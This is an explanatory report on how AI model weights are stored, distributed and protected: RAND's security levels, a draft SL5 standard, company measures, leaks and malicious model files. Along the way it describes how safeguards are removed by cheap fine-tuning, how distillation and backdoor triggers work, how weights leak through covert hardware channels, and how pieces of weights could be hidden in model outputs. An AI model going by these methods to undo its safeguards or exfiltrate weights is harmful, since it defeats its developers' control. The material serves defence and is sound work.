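# Storing, distributing and controlling access to AI model weights securely

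## What does it mean to keep model weights secure?

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training. A language model uses them to calculate its output from the text it receives, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. They are stored in one or more ordinary files, which anyone who can read them can copy. Keeping weights secure means deciding who may read, run or change these files, and enforcing that decision while the weights are in storage, moving across networks or in use on processors. Some developers, such as Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models private (closed weights). Others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish theirs for anyone to download (open weights).

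Developers need to guard the weights, as well as the code and training data, because training a model costs far more than running it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of its layers), but may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

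### A copy and an account

Most people who use a closed model never have access to its weights. They send a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can log the request, refuse it, charge for it or close the account. The developer has none of these controls over someone who has a copy of the weights. That person can run the model for as long as they have a machine capable of it, and the developer can't see what it produces.

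Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, and further training can undo it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that this takes only a few dozen examples and a few minutes. The same paper cites an experiment that compromised safeguards with ten examples, for under $0.20, through OpenAI's own paid service for customising models. Hosted models therefore share the weakness, but OpenAI can withdraw a model made with its service, whereas it could not withdraw a copy on someone else's computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly likens the risks of stolen weights to those of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

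A developer cannot recall leaked weights or cut off their use, whereas a company can revoke stolen access to a hosted model. Criminals sometimes hijack a company's paid access and resell it, a practice known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and of $1 million in total at some organisations before they ended the abuse by revoking the access. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

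Customers can also imitate a model without copying its weights. In distillation, they collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them, which produces new weights with some of the same abilities. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts against its own models. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Securing the original file does not prevent distillation, so developers have to monitor customer accounts for it.

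### How big the files are

A weight file's size is the number of parameters (individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. Developers often release weights at two bytes per parameter. Rounding them to one byte or half a byte, which engineers call quantisation, shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

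| Parameters | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |

Size gives the largest models a little protection. RAND argues that the transfer of terabytes of weights is easier to monitor than the theft of the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. But a terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of one gigabit per second can move it in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and a connection ten times faster can move it in about 13 minutes. A thief with full control of a server could also shrink the files before sending them by rounding the weights to lower precision. Small models lack this protection, since a 4 GB model fits on a memory stick.

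### Four states of a model

Model weights are stored on a disk or in a backup. They are in transit when they move between machines, for instance from a training cluster to a data centre that serves customers. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the processors' memory. The weights are in use while the model answers requests, as the chips repeatedly fetch them from memory and multiply with them.

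Ordinary encryption, which scrambles a file so that only the holder of a key can restore it, protects weights in storage and in transit. But a processor has to multiply with the actual numbers, so the operator must decrypt the weights before the model can work. From then on, anyone who can read the machine's memory can read the weights.

That exposure lasts because the weights stay the same across millions of requests. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising the layout of weights in the memory of graphics chips, points out that companies tend to train on purpose-built clusters which they control tightly, but serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres. For these reasons, it deals only with the serving stage. Weights can also leak through the chip itself. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) planted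 a malicious circuit in a wireless device with an AI accelerator, and showed on real hardware, with four models, that the circuit could send the weights out over a hidden channel. Most thieves could not carry out this attack, because somebody has to tamper with the device first, but encrypting the weights on disk would not have prevented it.

The main attempt to close the gap is the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to hide its memory from the machine's owner. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. The leaders ranked this kind of runtime protection for weights and other components fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

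### What can go wrong

Security engineers traditionally divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For model weights, it helps to add authorised use and revocation, because unauthorised people can gain access to a model without anyone copying it.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, presumably not counting leaks by people who had received the file legitimately. Later reports have made that finding out of date. Mitchell describes a case in which attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, admitted that a break-in the month before had reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and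 incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The company's first notice had reported no sign of unauthorised access to models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, so a host may need weeks to learn what an intruder reached. Neither case is reported to have involved the complete weights of a leading model.

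Integrity means that nobody can alter the weights unnoticed. The main danger is a backdoor, a change that makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in its input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that inspecting the weights' numerical values does not reveal a backdoor. The model also behaves normally until the trigger appears, so developers depend on testing, signatures and records of where a file came from. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that industry and government neglect integrity, while theft gets growing attention.

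Availability means that approved users can get the weights and run them when they need to. An attack that floods a data centre with traffic can prevent this, and so can the deletion of a file. Encryption does not protect availability and can harm it, because a developer who encrypts the only copy and then loses the key has permanently lost the model.

Authorised use means that only approved people run the model, wherever the weights are. In April 2026, a group of outsiders was found to be using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from previously leaked information. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. On that account, the group ran the model without moving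 the weights.

Revocation means ending a user's access after granting it. Fortune reported that the Mythos group still had access when the story broke. Anthropic could shut the group out because it ran the servers. Meta could not revoke access to its model after the model leaked in 2023.

Only part of this list applies to open weights. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. But a hospital that downloads the model still has to know that it received the developer's file and not an altered one, and it still needs a server to download from, so integrity and availability matter as much as ever. The victims of the Fireworks break-in also included users of open-weight models. Greig reports that the workplace software company Notion had used Fireworks to serve such models. Since the weights were already public, Notion's concern was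 its customers' data.

### Who has to be kept out

A claim that weights are "encrypted" or "protected" means little unless it specifies who cannot access them. Outside hackers have to break in, often with stolen passwords or through software the victim has installed, while insiders already have a login. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders, who can include contractors and vendors, are a significant one.

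Cloud operators own the machines that run other companies' models. If an operator encrypts a customer's disks and keeps the key, a thief who steals a disk can't read it, but the operator can, and so can anyone who breaks into the operator's systems. In Fireworks' second October incident, intruders reached its development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them.

Some customers only send requests to a model, while others receive the weights to run on their own premises. The second group are entitled to hold the weights, so the concern is what they do with them. Other network participants are also a concern when strangers' computers store or run parts of a model, as in peer-to-peer systems and some blockchain projects, because there may be no employer or contract to restrain them.

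Of all attackers, states have the most patience and money. RAND cites a remark by a director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and adds that a company's task is much harder if its own country's intelligence services are after its weights. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, range from defending against amateurs to defending against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

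### The basic tools, and Alice's model

A handful of cryptographic tools turn up in nearly every scheme for storing or delivering weights.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. So someone who has the correct hash from a trustworthy source can check whether a terabyte of weights has been altered, even if the weights came from a source they don't trust.

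Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to scramble a file and to restore it. It is fast enough for files of any size, but sender and receiver must already share the key. Good schemes also authenticate the file, so decryption fails if anyone has changed it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) shows that without authentication, an attacker who cannot decrypt a model might still work out its weights by flipping bits in the encrypted file and watching how the model's answers change.

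Public-key encryption uses a public key, which its owner shares freely and anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt. This method removes the need for a shared secret but is suitable only for short messages. In a digital signature, the owner signs with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Key wrapping encrypts one key with another. Wrapping a symmetric key with a public key combines the speed of symmetric encryption with the convenience of public keys.

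Suppose Alice has a 1-terabyte model and wants Bob, and nobody else, to have it.

1. Alice computes the hash of the weight file and signs the hash with her private signing key.
2. She picks a random 32-byte key and encrypts the weights with it. She can now put the encrypted file anywhere, even on a public server.
3. She wraps the 32-byte key under Bob's public key and sends him the result, a few hundred bytes, along with the signed hash.
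4. Bob unwraps the key with his private key, decrypts the file, hashes what comes out, and checks that hash against Alice's signature.

A stranger who downloads the encrypted file cannot read the weights without the key. If someone replaces the file, Bob can detect the change by checking Alice's signature, provided that he got her public key from a source he trusts. A valid signature shows that these are the weights Alice meant to send, but the check also passes if her model had a backdoor before she signed it.

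When Carol becomes a customer, Alice repeats only the third step, using Carol's public key. For a thousand customers, she stores one encrypted terabyte and a thousand wrapped keys, which at 256 bytes each total about a quarter of a megabyte. Encrypting the model separately for each customer would require storing a thousand terabytes.

If Alice later falls out with Bob, she can encrypt the next version under a new key and not wrap that key for him. But the version he has already decrypted stays on his disk, and he can run it, retrain it or send it to anyone.

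## How do AI companies store closed weights, and how well are they protected?

A company that keeps its weights closed never sends customers a copy, so it avoids Alice's problem with Bob. But it has to make many copies for its own use. It keeps a master copy and backups, and every data centre that answers requests loads the weights into its processors' memory, often many times over. Researchers also need the weights, to train the model further or to study how it works inside. As the business grows, the weights are copied to more places. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that customers can use Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

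The company therefore wants thousands of machines to use the weights while almost nobody can copy them. RAND considers this feasible because most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the whole file. A researcher can test a model by sending it prompts through an internal tool that returns only answers, so a thief who takes over the researcher's account also gets only answers, not the weights.

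### RAND's five levels

Companies, officials and journalists now mostly describe weight security in the terms of RAND's 2024 framework. RAND built it from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- using stolen passwords or other credentials
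- undermining the system that controls access
- getting around the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as copying a model through its answers
- reaching data or networks by less obvious routes
- breaking into buildings or tampering with machines
- compromising a supplier
- recruiting, bribing or threatening staff

RAND listed an attack if it found a real case, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely. For a few advanced attacks that only some states use, it accepted several experts' word, without public evidence, that real cases had occurred.

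RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Their rough resources | Typical demands, beyond the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security, such as protected logins and up-to-date software |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stay on company servers, and staff have only the access they need |
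| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies, in a central and monitored store; interfaces that resist copying; a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | More isolation, protection of weights in use, tighter limits on what can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, purpose-built hardware |

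If a criminal takes over an engineer's laptop, the measures up to SL3 obstruct the theft of the weights at several points. Most laptops have no access to the weights, because staff can reach only what their jobs require (least privilege). If this engineer does have access, a second employee may still have to approve each request (two-person approval). If the second employee approves the criminal's request by mistake, a hardened interface lets the criminal run the model but not copy the weights. The company also keeps only a few copies, all in one monitored store, so there is no forgotten duplicate on a test server to steal instead.

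All of these defences depend on software that enforces the rules. An attacker who takes control of the access system can grant requests without anyone's approval, so the higher levels rely more on isolation and hardware. In 2024, RAND thought that robust protection against the most capable states was not yet possible, and that companies would need help from the national security community to achieve it.

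The levels are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker by roughly averaging the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND also describes the classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum. Two careful reviewers could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether a company has reached SL3.

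### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into a standard that companies could implement. It published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The task force worked with security engineers from the leading AI companies. It thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, but says that an acknowledgement is not an endorsement. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

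Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than from selling access to it. RAND had assumed that a leading model must be available online to customers, which limits how far a company can isolate it. But a model used only by its developer can be kept on a network with no internet connection.

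The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is an air-gapped network, meaning it has no cable or radio link to any outside network. It can cover several sites, including offices in a city and data centres elsewhere, as long as every site meets the standard. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which hold the machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave has to fit in a single building.

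A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model would write the code in the outer zone. The company would test and sign the code, and the machines in the enclave would run only code with a valid signature. The same rule would cover training, running the model and studying its internals. AI systems that carry out research experiments would do so in confined environments in the outer zone, away from the weights.

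Signing keeps a thief's program out of the enclave, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could still get data out by combining several permitted operations, and note that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop this. They also want stronger security features in the chips, which would take manufacturers years to develop.

Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, following a rule of the US National Security Agency (NSA). If one device has a flaw or a back door, the other still protects the traffic. The buildings would follow parts of the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with double-doored entrances to stop anyone slipping in behind an employee, and shielding to block the radio signals that computers give off. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the protected areas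 without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs.

Each enclave would have a physical limit on outgoing data. If the company needed to move more than the limit allowed, for example to copy a new model to another data centre, staff would have to carry the data on encrypted disks.

That rule raises the draft's hardest open question, whether a company could still train one model across several sites. During training, machines keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters, and a full set of corrections is about as large as the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, one exchange over a gigabit link takes more than two hours, whereas a training step normally takes seconds or minutes. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible or have to work very differently. As a speculative example, they suggest that sites using reinforcement learning (training by trial and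 reward) could swap corrections once a day on disks. They also ask whether several encryption devices in a row could make long-distance links safe enough, and invite evidence either way.

The SL5 draft leaves open whether companies need the state's help to vet staff, since a private employer can't investigate people the way a government can. Training data also has to cross the air gap from outside, so an attacker could plant material in it to sabotage a model or make it misbehave. The draft requires companies to hold incoming data in a separate area until both software and people have checked it, but concedes that no existing method reliably detects such material made by a skilled attacker.

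### What a bandwidth limit buys

The limit on outgoing data is meant to work even if every other defence has failed and a thief already controls a server in the enclave and can read the weights. Sending 1 terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | The same model compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
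| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

At the lowest speed, the company has three months to notice the theft. If it catches the thief on day 40, the thief has 43% of the weights file, which isn't enough for a working model.

Compressing the file shortens the theft in direct proportion. The figures in the last column are for a model of 500 billion parameters that the thief has rounded from two bytes per parameter to half a byte. The thief may not mind the loss of quality, since a slightly worse copy of a leading model is still worth having. A method that shrank the file tenfold would cut 93 days to about 9. The theft would also take about 9 days if ten enclaves held the same model and the thief controlled a server in each, because every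 server could send a different tenth of the file.

The calculation assumes that the outputs a company wants to let out are much smaller than the weights, because the limit has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. A thousand tokens of text take up about 4.5 kilobytes, so an internal research model that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 45 kilobytes a second, well under 1 megabit per second. If the limit were 45 kilobytes a second, a thief who used all of it would need about 257 days to copy out 1 terabyte. A popular public service might produce 10 million tokens a second across all its customers, and a limit high enough for that traffic would let 1 terabyte out in about 6 hours.

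This makes bandwidth limits much stronger for a model that only researchers use than for one that serves the public. A company could strengthen the limits for a public model by applying them to each data centre or server separately. It could also compress the permitted text, which would allow a lower limit. But models that produce images or video need far more bandwidth than those that produce text.

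A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so it has to be combined with guards, searches and controls on who can copy to a disk. It doesn't prevent distillation either, which is why Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

### What the companies say they do

Anthropic has published more about its weight security than most of its rivals. It groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and applies the third (ASL-3) to models that could give real help to someone building, for example, a biological weapon. According to its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned in October 2024 to end permanent access to weights and give researchers tools that didn't require it. It also planned to create fake weight files to help detect anyone who opened them.

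When Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, it reported limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person authorisation and control over the software on employees' machines. The February 2026 risk report has a fuller list of ten measures, several of which make stolen passwords less useful. Staff log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page cannot copy, and only devices that the company manages can reach systems with weights. Users of the most powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Requests from outside approved networks fail even with valid credentials.

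Other measures target intruders who get further. Employees' devices run only approved software, and barriers between parts of the network make it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one. A second employee must approve access to weights. Cloud rules prevent anyone from saving weights outside the protected area, the bandwidth limits slow down a large transfer, and a central monitoring system looks for unusual activity. Anthropic does not publish the bandwidth limits, so outsiders can't tell whether they would delay a thief by an hour or a month.

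Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attackers that are not states, including criminals, activists and corporate spies. It is not meant to stop state attackers who chain together zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about). It is also not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic widened this insider exclusion in May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

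Later reports have kept this boundary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the appendix on weights in Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026. Sophisticated insiders and states with new exploit chains remain out of scope, and Anthropic states that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop them. The appendix still lists the ten measures, but Anthropic has redacted caveats on six without revealing which. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the rule on second approvals. Anthropic may have good reasons to hide weak points from attackers, but the redactions mean that the public list shows which measures exist and not how well they work.

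Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies. It expects attackers to gain from better AI faster than defenders do. And as it gets better at checking who its customers are and at preventing distillation, other ways of getting at its models' abilities become harder, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

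Both 2026 reports rely on Anthropic's own account, but they include some unflattering admissions. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It thought the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure from the August report. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic fixed the flaw on the day it found out, and nobody took any weights. The contractors only sent requests to the model, so the incident did not test the defences around the weights.

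OpenAI has described a similar arrangement in less detail. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in June 2024, it wrote that several people must approve access to stored research weights, that private links keep the storage off the open internet, and that its research network can send data only to destinations on an approved list. It withheld the details of how it detects intruders. A bandwidth limit complements an approved list because it restricts how much data can leave, even if a thief gets control of an approved destination.

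Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels as targets. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security of about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole industry and depended on the abilities a model might reach, so they don't show how Google protects its own weights today. Google DeepMind also pointed out that one company's precautions protect society much less if its competitors don't take them too, since a thief can target the company with the weakest security.

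None of these policies is legally binding. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as a voluntary framework. The company found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid and dropped them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, relies instead on published goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic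 disputed this description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story.

Anthropic's objection matters for the exact rating because many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3 can't be seen from outside, such as how many copies of the weights exist and who can approve access to them. A reviewer who can't inspect these has to rely on interviews and published documents, and could rate a company too high or too low. The rating also applies to each company as a whole (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026), so it doesn't show whether a company guards its best model more closely than the rest.

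But the broader finding hardly depends on the reviews, at least for Anthropic. The company had already written in August that it could not stop the most capable state attackers. Its definition of a sophisticated insider may also explain the phrase "just below". RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out those who work most closely with the weights, so a company could carry out everything in ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on that point. There is less public evidence about OpenAI, and the claim about it rests mostly on Rosen and the two unnamed people.

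Even the lower rating would not mean the companies are careless. SL3 security is meant to stop a well-organised criminal group with a million dollars to spend. The attackers that worry Rosen have up to a billion dollars and can do things criminals can't, such as intercept equipment on its way to a data centre.

### What isolation would cost

Many of the measures that get a company to SL3 are only a small inconvenience to researchers. Physical security keys add a few seconds to a login, and most experiments can be done with a tool that returns answers instead of files. The measures aimed at states interfere more with ordinary work. On an air-gapped network, programmers can't download a software library or look up an error message online, and their AI assistants have to run inside the network too. New code that touches the weights has to be tested and signed first. If each change takes an hour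 to make and another hour to approve, a researcher who used to try eight changes in a working day can try four, unless they find something else to do while they wait.

Anthropic planned to build a very small imitation of a secure research environment, with isolated networks and a few restricted remote connections, to find out how much it would slow people down (*Previous goals*, 2026). In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from May to September to free staff for a long list of smaller security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

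By October, Anthropic (2026) was a little more positive. It reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it gave no figure. It had put less effort into the physical security these environments would need. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", and aims to complete most of the smaller improvements by 1 July 2027.

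The same update describes a cheaper project that does little to disrupt research. Anthropic built a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, to catch an attacker who has secretly altered a model. The system might also make theft harder. A thief who hides pieces of the weights in seemingly ordinary answers would have to change those answers, which could make them fail the check.

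Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require more of them. The companies have a reason to hold back, because a company that isolates its research while its rivals do not will probably fall behind. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also notes that stronger security could be very costly for them. Requiring the same security of all companies would reduce the competitive disadvantage, at least among those in the same country.

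The protection this spending would buy is less certain. Nobody has shown that a complete SL5 network can withstand a determined state, and the draft expresses doubt about some of its own parts. Faisal reports that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies threaten current encryption, which makes encrypted links between sites look less secure. Still, a partial version could be worth having. A company could start by moving one internal model into a single building behind a low bandwidth limit, which would avoid both the long-distance links and the demands of serving the public. It would learn what the arrangement costs before having to rely on it.

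Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard for a situation in which AI systems can automate the work of large teams of top researchers. They do not expect companies to be able to meet it before 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks that its systems could plausibly do such work as soon as early 2027, which is a reason to start working towards the standard early.

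## How are weights distributed through public hubs, and can a user tell that a file is genuine?

Developers of open-weight models usually put them on a model hub, a website that stores models for others to download. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, with over 2 million models.

Each model on the hub has a repository, a folder that holds the weights and the smaller files needed to run them. These include a configuration file that describes the architecture and a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model works with. The repository also has a model card, which describes what the model is for. The repository's owner chooses who can download these files.

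| Setting | Who can download the files | What the owner can do about a particular user |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Nothing |
| Gated, automatic approval | Any logged-in user who agrees to share a username and email address | Block them later |
| Gated, manual approval | Users the owner accepts | Refuse them, or block them later |
| Private | The owner, or members of the organisation that owns the repository | Remove them from the organisation |

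According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models*, the owner of a gated model can add questions to the access request form, such as the applicant's employer or country, and can download a list of applicants. The owner can also block users in the European Union, whom the hub identifies by IP address. But applicants can lie on the form, and anyone can get a foreign IP address from a commercial VPN for a few dollars a month.

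A program that downloads models usually identifies itself with an access token, a string of characters that stands in for a user's password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds. A read token opens every repository its owner can read, a write token also allows changes, and a fine-grained token can cover just one model. A leaked write token is especially dangerous because whoever finds it can replace a model's files as if they were the owner. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, so the owner can cancel one without affecting the others. Anyone who finds a leaked token can report it to Hugging Face, which cancels it immediately and emails the owner.

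Cancelling a token or blocking a user prevents further downloads but does not remove the copies that the user already has.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta relied on approval of this kind when it announced LLaMA, its first widely known language model, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

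On the same day, someone proposed that Meta add the link to its own documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub. A day later, another proposal listed copies on Hugging Face. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, and the company did. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the weights from another site, and GitHub took the program down the next day.

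Each request succeeded with the company that received it, but the model kept spreading. CyberScoop reported that it was already available through a variety of torrents. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

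Three months later, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive that the protections had been "seemingly minimal". In the letter, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead.

Even if better vetting had halved each approved user's risk of leaking the files, the overall risk of a leak would have fallen by less than half. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the files, whether on purpose or because someone hacks them, and these chances are independent. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Halving each user's risk would lower this to about 39%. The senators' alternative avoids the problem because users would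 never hold the files, but it would also prevent some of the research Meta wanted to encourage.

Meta soon opened its models much further, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Users still had to apply for access to Llama 2 and later versions on the hub. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a 2024 thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains of a long wait for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Another user replies that there are copies without a gate, such as those uploaded by Unsloth, a company that makes tools for customising models. Meta's licence lets people share the models if they pass on its terms, so these copies were not leaks. But an applicant whom Meta had ignored or rejected could use them to get nearly the same weights without filling in a form. Meta's record of who had accepted its terms through the gate was therefore not a full record of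 who had the model.

### Judging a model by its name

People who download a copy from someone other than the developer have to trust that person not to have changed it. They also have to notice whose copy it is, because attackers often give their repositories names that resemble well-known ones and may inflate their popularity. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that installed software for stealing data, according to Claw Times. The repository had 667 likes, most of them apparently from automatically created accounts, and showed 244,000 downloads, a count the attackers may also have inflated.

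### Files that run code when opened

Some model files can run malicious code as soon as someone loads them. The risk comes mainly from pickle, the standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another runs it. A legitimate model file uses these instructions to rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious one can use them to send commands to the operating system while the file loads.

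*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a file that deletes everything on the developer's machine. It lists several other formats that are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, including HDF5 and ONNX, although Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks that used ONNX. Researchers have found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

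Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number format, dimensions and position of each table of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. Outside auditors have reviewed the format, and developers have since proposed encrypted versions of it.

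Safetensors has not replaced pickle. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. Of the 16,661 repositories in the last survey, 44.9% contained a pickle model and 21% contained only pickle models. The pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and together received more than 400 million downloads a month. Many repositories that have switched to safetensors still keep the old pickle file.

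These figures count files that could run code, whether or not they do anything harmful. More than 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. The figures do mean that loading pickle files is still routine, which makes it easier for a malicious one to go unnoticed. An earlier study that Kellas and colleagues cite found that the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

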